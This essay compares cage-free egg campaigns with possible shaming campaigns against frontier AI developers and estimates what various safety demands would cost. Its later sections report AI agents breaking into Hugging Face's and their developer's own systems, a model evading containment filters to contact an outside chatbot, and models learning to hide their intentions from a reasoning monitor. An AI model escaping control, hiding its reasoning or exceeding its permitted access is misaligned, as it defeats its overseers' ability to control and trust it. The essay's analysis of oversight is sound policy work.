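# Why frontier AI developers differ from consumer brands as campaign targets

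## How a shaming campaign makes a company concede

A shaming campaign is organised public pressure that names one company and ties its reputation to whether it meets a specific demand. Labour unions, civil rights groups, environmentalists and religious conservatives have all run such campaigns, and animal welfare groups have had striking success with them over the past decade. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that the American charity The Humane League founded in 2016, has won more than 2,500 promises from companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, according to Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance Has Helped Free Hundreds of Millions*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds much of this work.

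Some activists now want to use the same tactics against frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Food companies and AI developers have little in common, so any comparison has to start with why a food company concedes.

### One campaign from request to pledge

Noble Foods is Britain's biggest egg producer. In 2017 it sold free-range eggs under the Happy Egg Co. brand and caged eggs under a cheaper brand, Big and Fresh. That year, 4.3 million of its hens lived in cages.

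Campaigners usually begin by asking for a private meeting, where they present their demand and describe the campaign they will run if the company refuses. Compassion in World Farming (2018), a charity that prefers cooperation to protest, had already worked with Noble since 2011 and given awards to two of its brands. Noble's policy was to be 70% cage-free by 2020, and it had nearly got there. At this stage a company weighs the cost of changing against a campaign that may never happen.

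Noble already had less and less to lose by conceding. Britain's leading retailers had promised to stop selling caged eggs by 2025, so most of the cages were going to become useless anyway. McDougal (2017) reported in *Animal welfare group targets Noble Foods* that the caged share of the market had dropped from 54% to 37% in ten years. But Noble would lose flexibility by promising early, because the retailers had not said what they wanted instead. Noble's chief executive, Dale Burnett, complained about this to a meeting of free-range farmers that October, according to FarmingUK's *Anti-cage campaign against UK's leading egg company gains momentum*. The replacement might be barn eggs or some intensive form of free range, and a producer that guessed wrong would have built the wrong sheds.

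The Humane League's British branch took its campaign against Noble public in October 2017. The Humane League UK's *UK's biggest egg producer not so 'Noble'* demands that the company go 100% cage-free by 2025, the date the retailers had already accepted. The campaigners called for a boycott of Big and Fresh, but their stronger tactic was to accuse Noble of hypocrisy. They argued that people who bought Happy Eggs out of concern for hens were supporting a company that caged millions of them. Noble now had to consider the reputation of its premium brand as well as sales of its cheap one.

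Activists then staged stunts against Noble for months. They caged themselves under shopping trolleys in an Asda supermarket, marched dressed as zombie chickens at Halloween, and delivered coal to the company at Christmas. Nearly 70,000 people signed a petition. No single stunt could have cost Noble much, but its managers had to guess how long the stunts would go on and which retail customers would tire of them first.

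In March 2018 the protesters began targeting Noble's public relations agency, Spider, which replied that it should be free to represent clients who obeyed the law and kept high ethical standards. Two days later another charity, Animal Equality, published hidden-camera footage from a farm that supplied Noble. The farm was breaking the law, according to The Humane League UK's *New progress as leading UK egg producer agrees to end cages*, and it lost its industry quality mark. The next week activists began a five-day protest outside Noble's London office. On the second day no staff turned up, and a trade journalist called the protesters to ask about Noble's announcement that it would go entirely cage-free by 2025.

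Noble gave a different reason. In a statement that Just Food quoted, it called the pledge "the culmination of months of planning" with retailers and farmers. The two accounts are compatible. About 62% of Noble's eggs were already cage-free, and its largest customers were moving away from caged eggs. A five-month campaign was probably enough to get Noble to commit to a date and to converting the remaining 38%, though the same campaign might well have failed ten years earlier.

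Most targets concede before any protest takes place. In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League told executives at Carrefour, one of France's two largest retailers, that if they refused to make a cage-free pledge, demonstrators would turn up in chicken costumes and campaigners would try to make the brand synonymous with animal cruelty. The meeting broke down over the deadline, but Carrefour pledged a few months later, and France's other leading retailers soon followed. The Mexican bakery company Grupo Bimbo held out through several meetings. Campaigners then set 5 December as the date their campaign would launch, and the company produced a cage-free timeline on 4 December. These accounts come from the campaigners and their funder, though Open Philanthropy checked the advocates' version with senior executives at two companies that had pledged.

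### Johnston's rule

Tyler Johnston worked on The Humane League's corporate campaigns before leaving to explore similar work on AI. In a 2023 forum comment he reduced the company's decision to a comparison. Call the disruption cost D: what the campaign costs the company if it refuses, in sales, staff, share price, management time or regulation. Call the concession cost C: what the company loses, or expects to lose, by granting the demand. The company gives in when

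D ≥ C.

Both quantities are the company's own estimates, so a credible threat can work before anyone has protested. Campaigners can also win by reducing C, for instance by setting a distant deadline or by making the same demand of every competitor so that none loses ground by agreeing.

Johnston wrote that his rule came from experience "rather than any actual statistical analysis or rigorous thought", and he called it an oversimplification. Managers sometimes act on conscience. Conceding can also bring good publicity, which lowers C, or mark the company as an easy target, which raises it. He still thought that some equation like this explained most of the variation in which companies concede. *Tactics In Practice*, Faunalytics' review of the research for animal advocates, partly supports him. Campaigners told its researchers that companies resist because they fear higher costs and losing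 ground to competitors. But the evidence that campaigns cause pledges consists of case studies and suggestive timing, and nobody has built the database of targets, tactics and dates needed to test this properly.

The rule also covers only the decision to promise a change. D drops sharply once the protesters go home, but most of C falls due later, when the company has to change what it buys. The day after the first protests against it, the frozen-food chain Farmfoods pledged to drop caged eggs, according to The Humane League UK's *The moment we knew cages were over*. The British consumer magazine *Which?* reports that Farmfoods has since abandoned the pledge, telling customers that it could not find enough cage-free eggs at an acceptable cost. Faunalytics found in February 2026 that companies had fulfilled only 64% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2025. Campaigners who want the change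 itself have to maintain a threat for years.

### Luders's four cells

Joseph Luders, a political scientist, had developed a fuller version of the idea by studying why some businesses and officials gave in to protest during the American civil rights movement while others fought it. Turner and De Fazio explain in *Vacillators or Resisters?* that he rated each of the two costs as low or high and predicted a typical response for each combination.

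| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: opposes the demand firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Luders scored each demand separately, so a target can accommodate one demand and resist another. In the cases he studied, repression meant police and arrests. For a company, the nearest equivalent is a lawsuit or an injunction against the protesters. Noble Foods fits the left-hand column. It followed the market until the campaign raised the cost of doing so, and then it conceded.

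The grocery group Ahold Delhaize looks more like a vacillator. Only 29% of the eggs it sold in the United States in 2025 were cage-free, so it had far more left to convert than Noble did. The Humane League's *Ahold Delhaize Commits to Ending the Extreme Confinement of Hens* describes 15 months of pressure, with more than 250 protests and actions and over 100,000 messages to executives, followed by what it calls a historic victory in March 2026. Ahold Delhaize USA's *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2026) keeps the 2032 date for full conversion that the company had announced in December 2024, and adds interim milestones for 2026 and 2028 and a new style of shelf tag. Those additions make it easier to hold the company to its target, but they are much less than the campaigners' headline suggests.

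When both costs are high, Johnston's inequality still predicts either concession or refusal, while Luders expects the company to waver. Luders's view seems more realistic, because managers cannot estimate either cost precisely and a small change in the news can sway their decision.

Erin-Beth Turner and Gianluca De Fazio object that Luders leaves out emotion and ideology. They tested his scheme on Northern Ireland in 1968, where a civil rights movement demanded fair housing and equal votes for the Catholic minority. Television footage of police beating marchers had brought heavy pressure from London, while concessions would anger the government's loyalist supporters. The government as a whole wavered, as Luders would predict. It offered housing reform and an ombudsman but held back universal suffrage in local elections. William Craig, the minister of home affairs, however, pushed through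 a ban on marches that the police had not asked for, lost his post, and went on opposing the movement for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the scheme should account for a target's beliefs as well as its material losses.

That seems right, and company leaders can hold convictions as stubbornly as ministers do. But an observer who attributes every refusal to concede to ideology can explain any outcome without being able to predict it. Observers therefore need to estimate how much the leaders care before they know the outcome, using what the leaders said and did before the campaign began.

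### How the pressure reaches a firm

A campaign group has no power of its own over a company, so it works through people the company depends on. Customers can matter. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) reports that sales fell by 4.7% after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s. Investors can sell their shares or ask awkward questions, and Cheesecake Factory pledged to go cage-free on the day The Humane League met one of its large institutional shareholders. Staff have to walk past the protest every morning, as they did for weeks at Ahold Delhaize's headquarters while protesters played snare drums and vuvuzelas.

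A company's business partners often give in to pressure more easily than the company itself. A customer, supplier or financier that campaigners press for this reason is called an indirect target. Noble's public relations agency was one, and so were the dozens of university clients that The Humane League prompted to ask their caterer, Sodexo, to go cage-free. Sodexo conceded.

Regulators and lawmakers affect both sides of the inequality, because a company that expects a law loses less by complying early. Californians voted in 2008 to require enough room for hens to turn around and spread their wings, and a matching rule for all eggs sold in the state took effect in January 2015. The large wave of American cage-free pledges began that year. Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* lists the law among the conditions that made companies receptive.

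Brayden King, who studies social movements and corporations at Northwestern University, estimated in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. He drew on his own work and that of Monroe Friedman. King's own data cover 133 boycotts from 1990 to 2005 that appeared in at least one of five national newspapers. They leave out the many that went unreported, so the success rate for boycotts in general must be lower. Companies sometimes concede more than boycotters demand. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota and demanded that it pull a television advertisement. Toyota soon did so, and also announced plans to extend its relations with minority businesses and raise its minority-spending budget by 35%.

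*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott drew heavy press coverage, especially if their reputation had recently declined. Damage to reputation seemed to matter more than lost sales.

In his 2011 study, he examined what makes a boycott disruptive. He measured press coverage by counting newspaper articles, and market damage by the abnormal return on the company's shares, which is the actual return minus the return expected from the stock's usual relationship to the market, summed over the day of the announcement and the day after. Demonstrations, celebrity supporters and formal organisation brought more articles but did not affect the share price at first. The initial fall depended on the target, so choosing the right company mattered at least as much as campaigning well. Large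 companies received more coverage and had larger share losses, while companies with spare financial resources had smaller losses. Companies that placed high in a ranking of admired companies had smaller initial losses but attracted more coverage, and continuing coverage then pushed the share price down further.

These data are old, and King himself has wondered whether the effect is fading. He told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that activists on both sides of politics now target so many companies that a firm might do better to "wait it out".

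### The new targets

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest publicly available AI models in late 2026. Meta and Amazon are some way behind, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The groups campaigning against the race to build more powerful systems are small and use different methods, as Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* showed in November 2025. PauseAI, a network of local groups, wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general systems and holds lawful protests outside company offices. Stop AI split from PauseAI to practise civil disobedience and has blocked OpenAI's doors. ControlAI lobbies politicians and avoids demonstrations. Johnston later founded The Midas Project, whose campaigns against individual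 AI companies are the most similar to The Humane League's.

When Johnston first stated his rule, he doubted that it would carry over to AI developers. Switching to cage-free eggs has a cost with a known upper limit, but he could see no such limit on what a company might lose by falling behind in AI. On that view, developers are resisters, and a campaign the size of the one against Noble Foods would hardly affect them. A few weeks later he was much less sure, because even a small disruption is also expensive in a close race. That would make developers vacillators, liable to offer token concessions and take them back. Some demands may also cost a developer little enough to move it into the left-hand column of Luders's table. Which of his four cells these companies fall in is therefore an open question, and the answer may differ by demand.

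## What conceding costs: cage-free eggs and AI safety measures

Johnston doubted that shaming would work on AI developers because of what they might lose by giving in. Economists have measured the cost of switching to cage-free eggs. AI developers publish much less, but since 2025 they have released figures for a few safety measures.

### The price of going cage-free

The most detailed egg figures come from one commercial farm in the American Midwest. Matthews and Sumner (2015), in *Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production*, followed its costs over two flocks of hens, each of which laid for 60 weeks. The farm kept the same breed in three kinds of housing on one site. Its conventional house had cages for about 200,000 hens, its "enriched" house held 47,000 in larger cages with perches and nests, and its cage-free aviary held 50,000. The farm used the same accounting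 for all three. These were its costs in US cents per dozen eggs, with small rounding differences:

| | Conventional cages | Enriched cages | Cage-free aviary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 42.5 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Young hens | 14.8 | 14.3 | 22.1 |
| Labour | 1.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Energy and other | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Land, buildings and equipment | 5.8 | 12.0 | 16.2 |
| Total | 67.0 | 75.6 | 91.3 |

Operating costs, meaning everything except land, buildings and equipment, were 23% higher in the aviary than in the conventional house, and total costs were 36% higher. Feed was the largest cost in all three houses but differed little between them. Young hens for the aviary cost $1.85 more each because the farm had to raise them in a more expensive barn. During the laying cycle, 13.3% of the aviary hens died, compared with 4.8% in the conventional house. Aviary workers also had to pick up eggs laid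 on the floor.

Matthews and Sumner had no data on interest or depreciation, so the 36% depends on their assumption that the two together come to 10% a year. At 5%, the lower rate they tried, the gap shrinks from 24 cents a dozen to 19. They also studied only one farm, and its managers couldn't choose the best breed and feed for each house because they were running scientific experiments.

Campaigners use a similar number. In *Egg Cost Myths We Are No Longer Buying*, an article for The Humane League, Wisner (2025) puts the difference at 19 cents a dozen, or 25% of production cost. She argues that shops charge $1 to $2.50 more for cage-free eggs because they can. Target, for example, sells them for $2.99 in Michigan, where the law bans eggs from caged hens, and for $4.69 in Chicago.

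Other estimates go much higher. Trejo-Pech and Thompson (2021), in *Discounted cash flow valuation of conventional and cage-free production investments*, updated the same farm's data and calculated that farmers would need a price 74% above the conventional one to find cage-free eggs equally profitable. A smaller premium would keep a cage-free farm in business, because conventional farms in their model earn about twice what investors require. *The Transition to Cage-Free Eggs* (Caputo, Lusk and colleagues, 2023), published by the American food industry association FMI, reports that egg producers expected costs to rise by at least 8% to 19%, depending on the type of expense. Producers also said in interviews that it was hard to borrow money to build or convert cage-free housing without longer-term commitments from retailers.

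For a chain that buys 100 million eggs a year, or about 8.3 million dozen, going cage-free costs about $1.6 million a year at 19 cents a dozen, and $2 million at Matthews and Sumner's 24 cents. If the chain had to pay the whole 74% premium on Trejo-Pech and Thompson's conventional price of 85 cents a dozen, it would cost $5.3 million. The chain might also lose some sales, since Caputo and colleagues found that 55% of shoppers choose eggs mainly on price. But the cost of conceding is bounded, as Johnston said. The chain can estimate all of it before agreeing to anything, and can pass some of it on to customers.

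### Five demands on an AI developer

The demands campaigners make of AI developers differ enormously in cost. The cheapest is probably to publish a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is about 20 pages long. Developers have not published what these documents cost to write, but a generous guess is $5 million, enough to pay ten specialists $1 million a year each for six months. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, or about $5 million every 40 minutes.

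A developer gives up more when a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Its Preparedness Framework uses that word for a model that can break into well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Eleven days after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI's stated aim was to extend its safeguards.

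Accepting outside tests costs little more in cash. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). It has not published what the assessment cost. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), experts said the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A routine outside test of one model should cost less, because the investigators of the break-in had to reconstruct weeks of activity by many agents.

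Developers seem to worry more about losing control of outside testing. A company that invites testers can choose who they are, when they come and what they see. New York legislator Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If he is right, the company expects compulsory audits to harm it far more than paying the auditors would.

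Some safeguards require a measurable amount of extra computing, and that amount has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper, describes filters that check what users ask the company's Claude models and what the models answer. The filters are meant to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

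A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a two-stage system, with a lightweight check that reads every exchange and a larger classifier as the second stage. Its overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. If the previous generation cost about as much as the 2025 filters, the new one adds less than 1% to the cost of inference. It refused 0.05% of real users' queries.

Monitoring models during training and testing costs more. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded a system that reads its models' actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored. OpenAI has not revealed what share of its total computing is monitored and will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI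 puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitored work used a quarter of a developer's computing, monitoring would add 5% to the total.

Delaying a release is a much bigger request. It would cost Anthropic the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in, but its existing models would stay on sale and its subscribers would keep paying. The loss from a four-week delay would therefore be less than $5.2 billion, which is what the company would lose if it earned nothing in that time, at $185 million a day.

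Anthropic's revenue growth gives a rough upper estimate of the cost of a four-week delay in releasing new models. Revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter to the third. If new models caused all of this growth, and the delay pushed the whole curve back by four weeks, third-quarter revenue would have been about $15.1 billion instead of $17 billion, a loss of $1.9 billion. Some of that money would arrive later, when waiting customers bought the new model.

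The true cost could still be higher, because business customers might switch to a rival during the wait and stay there. Developers also use their best models to build the next ones. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own. Keeping a new model from researchers as well as the public would therefore slow development of the next one. OpenAI cautions that research as a whole has sped up less than such figures might suggest.

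The most expensive demand is that a developer halt training or automated research under stated conditions. If a three-month halt wiped out a quarter's growth of 47% at a company of Anthropic's size, the company would forgo about $8 billion of revenue in the next quarter alone. This is a guess, since recent growth may not continue and much of it comes from selling existing models to new customers.

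| Demand | Rough cost to the developer | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | About $5 million | A model that reaches a threshold |
| Accept outside testing | Probably under $15 million | Damaging findings, loss of control |
| Run extra safeguards | From under 1% of inference computing to about 20% of the computing monitored | Wider coverage |
| Delay a release by four weeks | Up to about $1.9 billion in one quarter | Customers who leave for good |
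| Halt training for three months | About $8 billion in the next quarter | Rivals who keep going, no end date |

### Whether the cost has a ceiling

Johnston's worry that falling behind in AI has no such limit applies mainly to the last two rows. He gave the example of Google, whose managers declared a "code red" in 2023 after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, even though Google had more than 90% of the search market. If a much smaller rival could alarm Google, Johnston reasoned, a campaign would have to threaten huge losses before a developer accepted meaningful safeguards.

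Google now offers one of the strongest public models, so the episode is better evidence of managers' fear of falling behind than of the actual cost of doing so. That fear still matters because the concession cost in Johnston's rule is the company's own estimate, but the fear also raises the cost of any disruption.

OpenAI's decision to stop part of its own work in the summer of 2026 is a test of the argument. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems as well as Hugging Face's, it shut down a service that its training runs needed, then restored it with tight restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave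 no sum.

Some of the restrictions were less disruptive than they sounded. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra could run only in more secure research environments. In the following week, computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. This implies that total computing in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. But these figures cover a single week. The July shutdown caused a sharp decline in training, and OpenAI has not published how much of that decline other work offset.

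OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The quick release is weak evidence that the slowdown did OpenAI little harm, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the slowdown would affect later models.

On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In a second pause, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools. About four weeks later, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had restarted.

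OpenAI still has one of the three strongest sets of public models after both pauses. A developer can evidently stop some of its most advanced work for several weeks without losing its place among the leaders, which counts against the strongest version of Johnston's worry. This evidence is limited because the pauses were partial and OpenAI chose them after serious incidents, when continuing also had disadvantages. No campaign had to persuade its managers that something had gone wrong. Anthropic did not pause that summer. It cited a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary while its safeguards held. Anthropic may have gained customers as a result, and nobody can observe how well OpenAI would have done without pausing.

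Whether the cost of a halt has a ceiling depends largely on how the halt is supposed to end. A two-week pause has a limit that managers can plan around. OpenAI made its restart depend on meeting a security standard, and Helen Toner, a former board member, told reporters this was the right approach because a developer needs enough time to meet a safety bar and a fixed delay may not provide it. A fixed pause costs a developer little enough for campaigners to win it, but it may end before anyone has solved the problem. A conditional pause might never end if the condition is hard enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". A demand to stop until someone had solved them would put no ceiling on the cost, so Johnston's argument applies to it in full.

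### What the cheap demands achieve

Publishing a framework and accepting outside tests cost about as much in dollars as switching to cage-free eggs, and far less relative to company size. The newest jailbreak filters are also cheap. Comparing the 20% for monitoring with the 36% for aviary eggs understates the burden on AI developers, because computing is one of their largest costs, while eggs are one of thousands of products a supermarket sells. Monitoring is affordable as long as it covers only the riskiest work.

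Johnston noted that his argument assumed meaningful safeguards were expensive. If they were cheap, he hoped friendly persuasion would be enough to win them. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests otherwise. OpenAI was already running chain-of-thought monitors on most of its internal coding agents and many of its frontier training runs, but not on the hacking evaluations in which the agents escaped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Adding the instructions and controls from the public ChatGPT product to the evaluation cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

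OpenAI, which had failed to use the safeguards, tested them only after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. Even so, it had cheap and apparently effective protection available and left it out of a dangerous test. If an outside group had asked beforehand which internal tests the monitors covered, it might have prevented the break-in at very little cost to OpenAI.

Some cheap measures would not have helped. Jailbreak filters guard against users who want dangerous help, but the July agents acted without any such user. Delaying a release, which is far from cheap, would not have helped either, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never planned to release. Monitoring also has a weakness, since OpenAI has found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions. The monitor would then become less useful just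 as the models became more dangerous.

An alert also needs someone to act on it. In late May, weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the staff who handled a related security incident in July did not understand the significance of this. In the September escape, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Campaigners could ask developers to test their shutdown systems regularly and publish the results, which would require little more than staff time and a few interrupted runs.

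## A handful of large targets instead of hundreds of companies

Campaigners who want even a cheap safeguard have to decide which company to ask first. Food campaigners could choose among thousands of companies, and they began with the easy ones. Johnston has described how animal groups started by getting local restaurants to stop serving foie gras. Each win made the next one easier, and the groups eventually got McDonald's to phase out eggs from caged hens across the United States.

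### How one win leads to the next

A small restaurant loses little by taking one dish off the menu and can lose a lot from a few weeks of protest at its door, so a group with a handful of volunteers can pressure it into doing so. That win changes both sides of Johnston's inequality for the next company. Managers who have watched a competitor give in raise their estimate of the disruption cost. The competitor's pledge also lowers their concession cost, because a rival that has made the same promise can't undercut them on price.

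Supply changes more slowly. Farmers rarely build cage-free barns until buyers insist on them, as Faunalytics explains, so the first companies to pledge help create a market that later ones can join. About 46% of American hens are now cage-free, up from 6% in 2015, though state laws account for some of the rise. A study of 44 countries over 13 years linked each new pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share, after allowing for legislation. A hundred pledges would add 3.5 points if that effect held steady.

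Late in the sequence, the companies that hold out become conspicuous. Campaigners named the German grocery group REWE in a ranking called *Fair and Fowl* after it dropped its cage-free pledge. The Humane League says REWE reinstated the pledge eleven days later and reported being 83% of the way to meeting it. *Did These Companies Keep Their Promises?* (2026), from The Humane League's American branch, similarly cites PepsiCo, Hershey and Campbell's, which have all gone fully cage-free, as proof that slower manufacturers are "making a choice".

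Campaigners are now trying to start the same process in Asia. In *Cage-free in the US*, an online discussion, a Humane League employee estimated that at most 2% to 3% of eggs in Asia were cage-free and said progress with Kewpie, a flagship Asian brand, was part of building momentum.

### Pledges made and pledges kept

More than 2,750 companies have now made cage-free pledges, according to the Open Wing Alliance (2026), which has grown to 84 organisations in 72 countries. Until recently, companies kept most of the pledges that had fallen due:

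| Date of count | Pledges due by the end of | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 2023 | 89% |
| July 2025 | 2024 | 92% |
| February 2026 | 2024 | 93% |
| February 2026 | 2025 | 64% |

The drop in the last row comes from more than 1,000 pledges that fell due in 2025. Food Industry Executive reported in 2024 that 1,342 pledges were due by the end of 2023. If about 1,400 were due before 2025 and companies kept 93% of them, they kept about 1,300. A rate of 64% on all 2,450 or so pledges means companies had kept about 1,570 in total, so they had kept only about 270 of the 2025 pledges, or roughly a quarter. This estimate is rough, and some companies had probably met their deadline without reporting it by February.

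These rates count companies rather than hens, so they overstate progress if the biggest buyers are the ones that fail, as a reader of Betts (2025), *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, pointed out. Some very big buyers have failed, including the American grocery chain Kroger, which missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Ryan (2026), *Unilever steps away from global cage-free commitments citing supply chain challenges*, reported that Unilever gave up its global pledge after reaching 68%, though it has met the pledge in Europe and North America.

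Distance from the campaigners' home markets seems to matter too. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, names ten multinationals that promised to be cage-free worldwide by 2025 but have not confirmed that they are in Asia. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels meet its pledge, but none in Greater China do.

The cage-free movement can absorb these failures because it has so many other wins, but a campaign against half a dozen companies has too few targets to make up for similar failures.

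### A list with no easy first target

Only about half a dozen Western companies train frontier models, and none is a small target like a local restaurant. If a food company refuses, campaigners can move to the next and return later with more pledges from others. But a refusal from Google would lose them one of the three leading developers and give the other two a new reason to refuse.

How much a single refusal matters depends on the demand. Each food company's pledge helps hens whether or not other companies make one. Some AI demands work the same way, since a developer that monitors its own tests reduces the risk from those tests whatever its rivals do. A win can even make it easier for the next developer to concede. For example, Anthropic has published how its jailbreak filters work, so others can copy them. But when a developer delays a release, its rivals can pick up the waiting customers,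 which gives them more to gain by refusing the same demand. When a demand is expensive to meet, one win can therefore make the next harder, the opposite of the effect that helped food campaigners.

### The campaign against Cognition

In June 2024 Johnston's new organisation, The Midas Project, tried to start small anyway. For its first major campaign it chose Cognition, a startup founded in late 2023 that made Devin, a coding agent that could browse the web and write and run programs on its own. The campaigners could find no published safety policy, and Cognition did not answer their emails. They asked it to release a safety framework, an industry-standard policy based on evaluations. Supporters could sign a petition, spread the campaign on social media, or email and call people with influence over the company.

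Johnston explained the choice in reply to a question under the launch post. The developers of the underlying models were some of the biggest companies in the world, and he thought the resources needed to win were proportional to the target's size. He said Cognition made high-risk systems, was far behind on safety, and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". He wanted to build up supporters and a reputation before taking on the larger companies, as the animal groups had done, but more quickly.

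The commenter who had asked the question thought Cognition was the wrong kind of company because it appeared to be a "wrapper" that built tools around other companies' models and did little training of its own. The commenter argued that much of the danger from AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals would come from developers using their own models for AI research. Companies like Cognition would probably be bought or fade away once the developers built similar agents themselves. It was also unclear whether faster progress on such tools was good or bad for safety. Johnston basically agreed that the model developers mattered more.

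The point about where the danger lies has held up. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were OpenAI's own, running in an internal test, and a safety framework at Cognition would not have stopped them. The prediction that such companies would fade has so far been wrong, at least for Cognition. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* reports revenue at an annual rate of $492 million and lists Goldman Sachs, the US Army and the US Navy as customers.

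Cognition responded to the campaign by publishing an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a product. The campaigners had asked how the company would test the product for danger, so the policy was at best a token concession. In a funding appeal at the end of 2024, The Midas Project admitted that it had no strong record of changing how AI companies govern themselves. Johnston blamed his group's lack of influence and suggested that a campaign needs a critical mass before companies take the threat to their reputation seriously.

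One weak result can't settle whether the food campaigners' method works on AI companies. The group had spent less than $25,000 since that summer, and the money also paid for a petition against OpenAI and other projects. A better-funded campaign might have won. But the episode does show how large even a small target is in this industry. Cognition, which Johnston considered small, had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars, thousands of times what his group had spent. Even if it had conceded, the companies that mattered most would still have been far larger.

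### Money and lawyers

When The Midas Project made that appeal, Johnston was its only full-time employee. It had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for a year at its current size. Cognition now takes in that much in under an hour. The Midas Project's largest institutional grant was $31,000, and Johnston had heard that some funders found this kind of adversarial work too risky to support.

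Animal charities are also far poorer than the supermarkets they target, and their campaigns can still succeed. The outcome depends more on whether the company thinks it worthwhile to use its resources against its critics. A food company facing one demand among many has little reason to fight a movement in court. OpenAI, by contrast, subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit critics in 2025.

OpenAI was then converting its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation, and Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, was suing to stop it. As part of that case, OpenAI sent groups that had criticised it subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. The recipients included the San Francisco Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, and Encode, which works on AI legislation. According to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), the recipients called the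 subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation.

Johnston received his subpoena at home. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston later said OpenAI wanted every text message and document his group had about the restructuring, and asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to. Encode had three full-time staff. A sheriff's deputy brought its subpoena to Nathan Calvin, an employee, as he sat down to dinner. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, quotes Calvin as saying that OpenAI asked for his private communications about SB 53, a Californian bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies.

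OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he argued Encode had sided with Musk and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that using a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. He also wrote that The Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that it had existed for 19 months, had never taken money from Musk, and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

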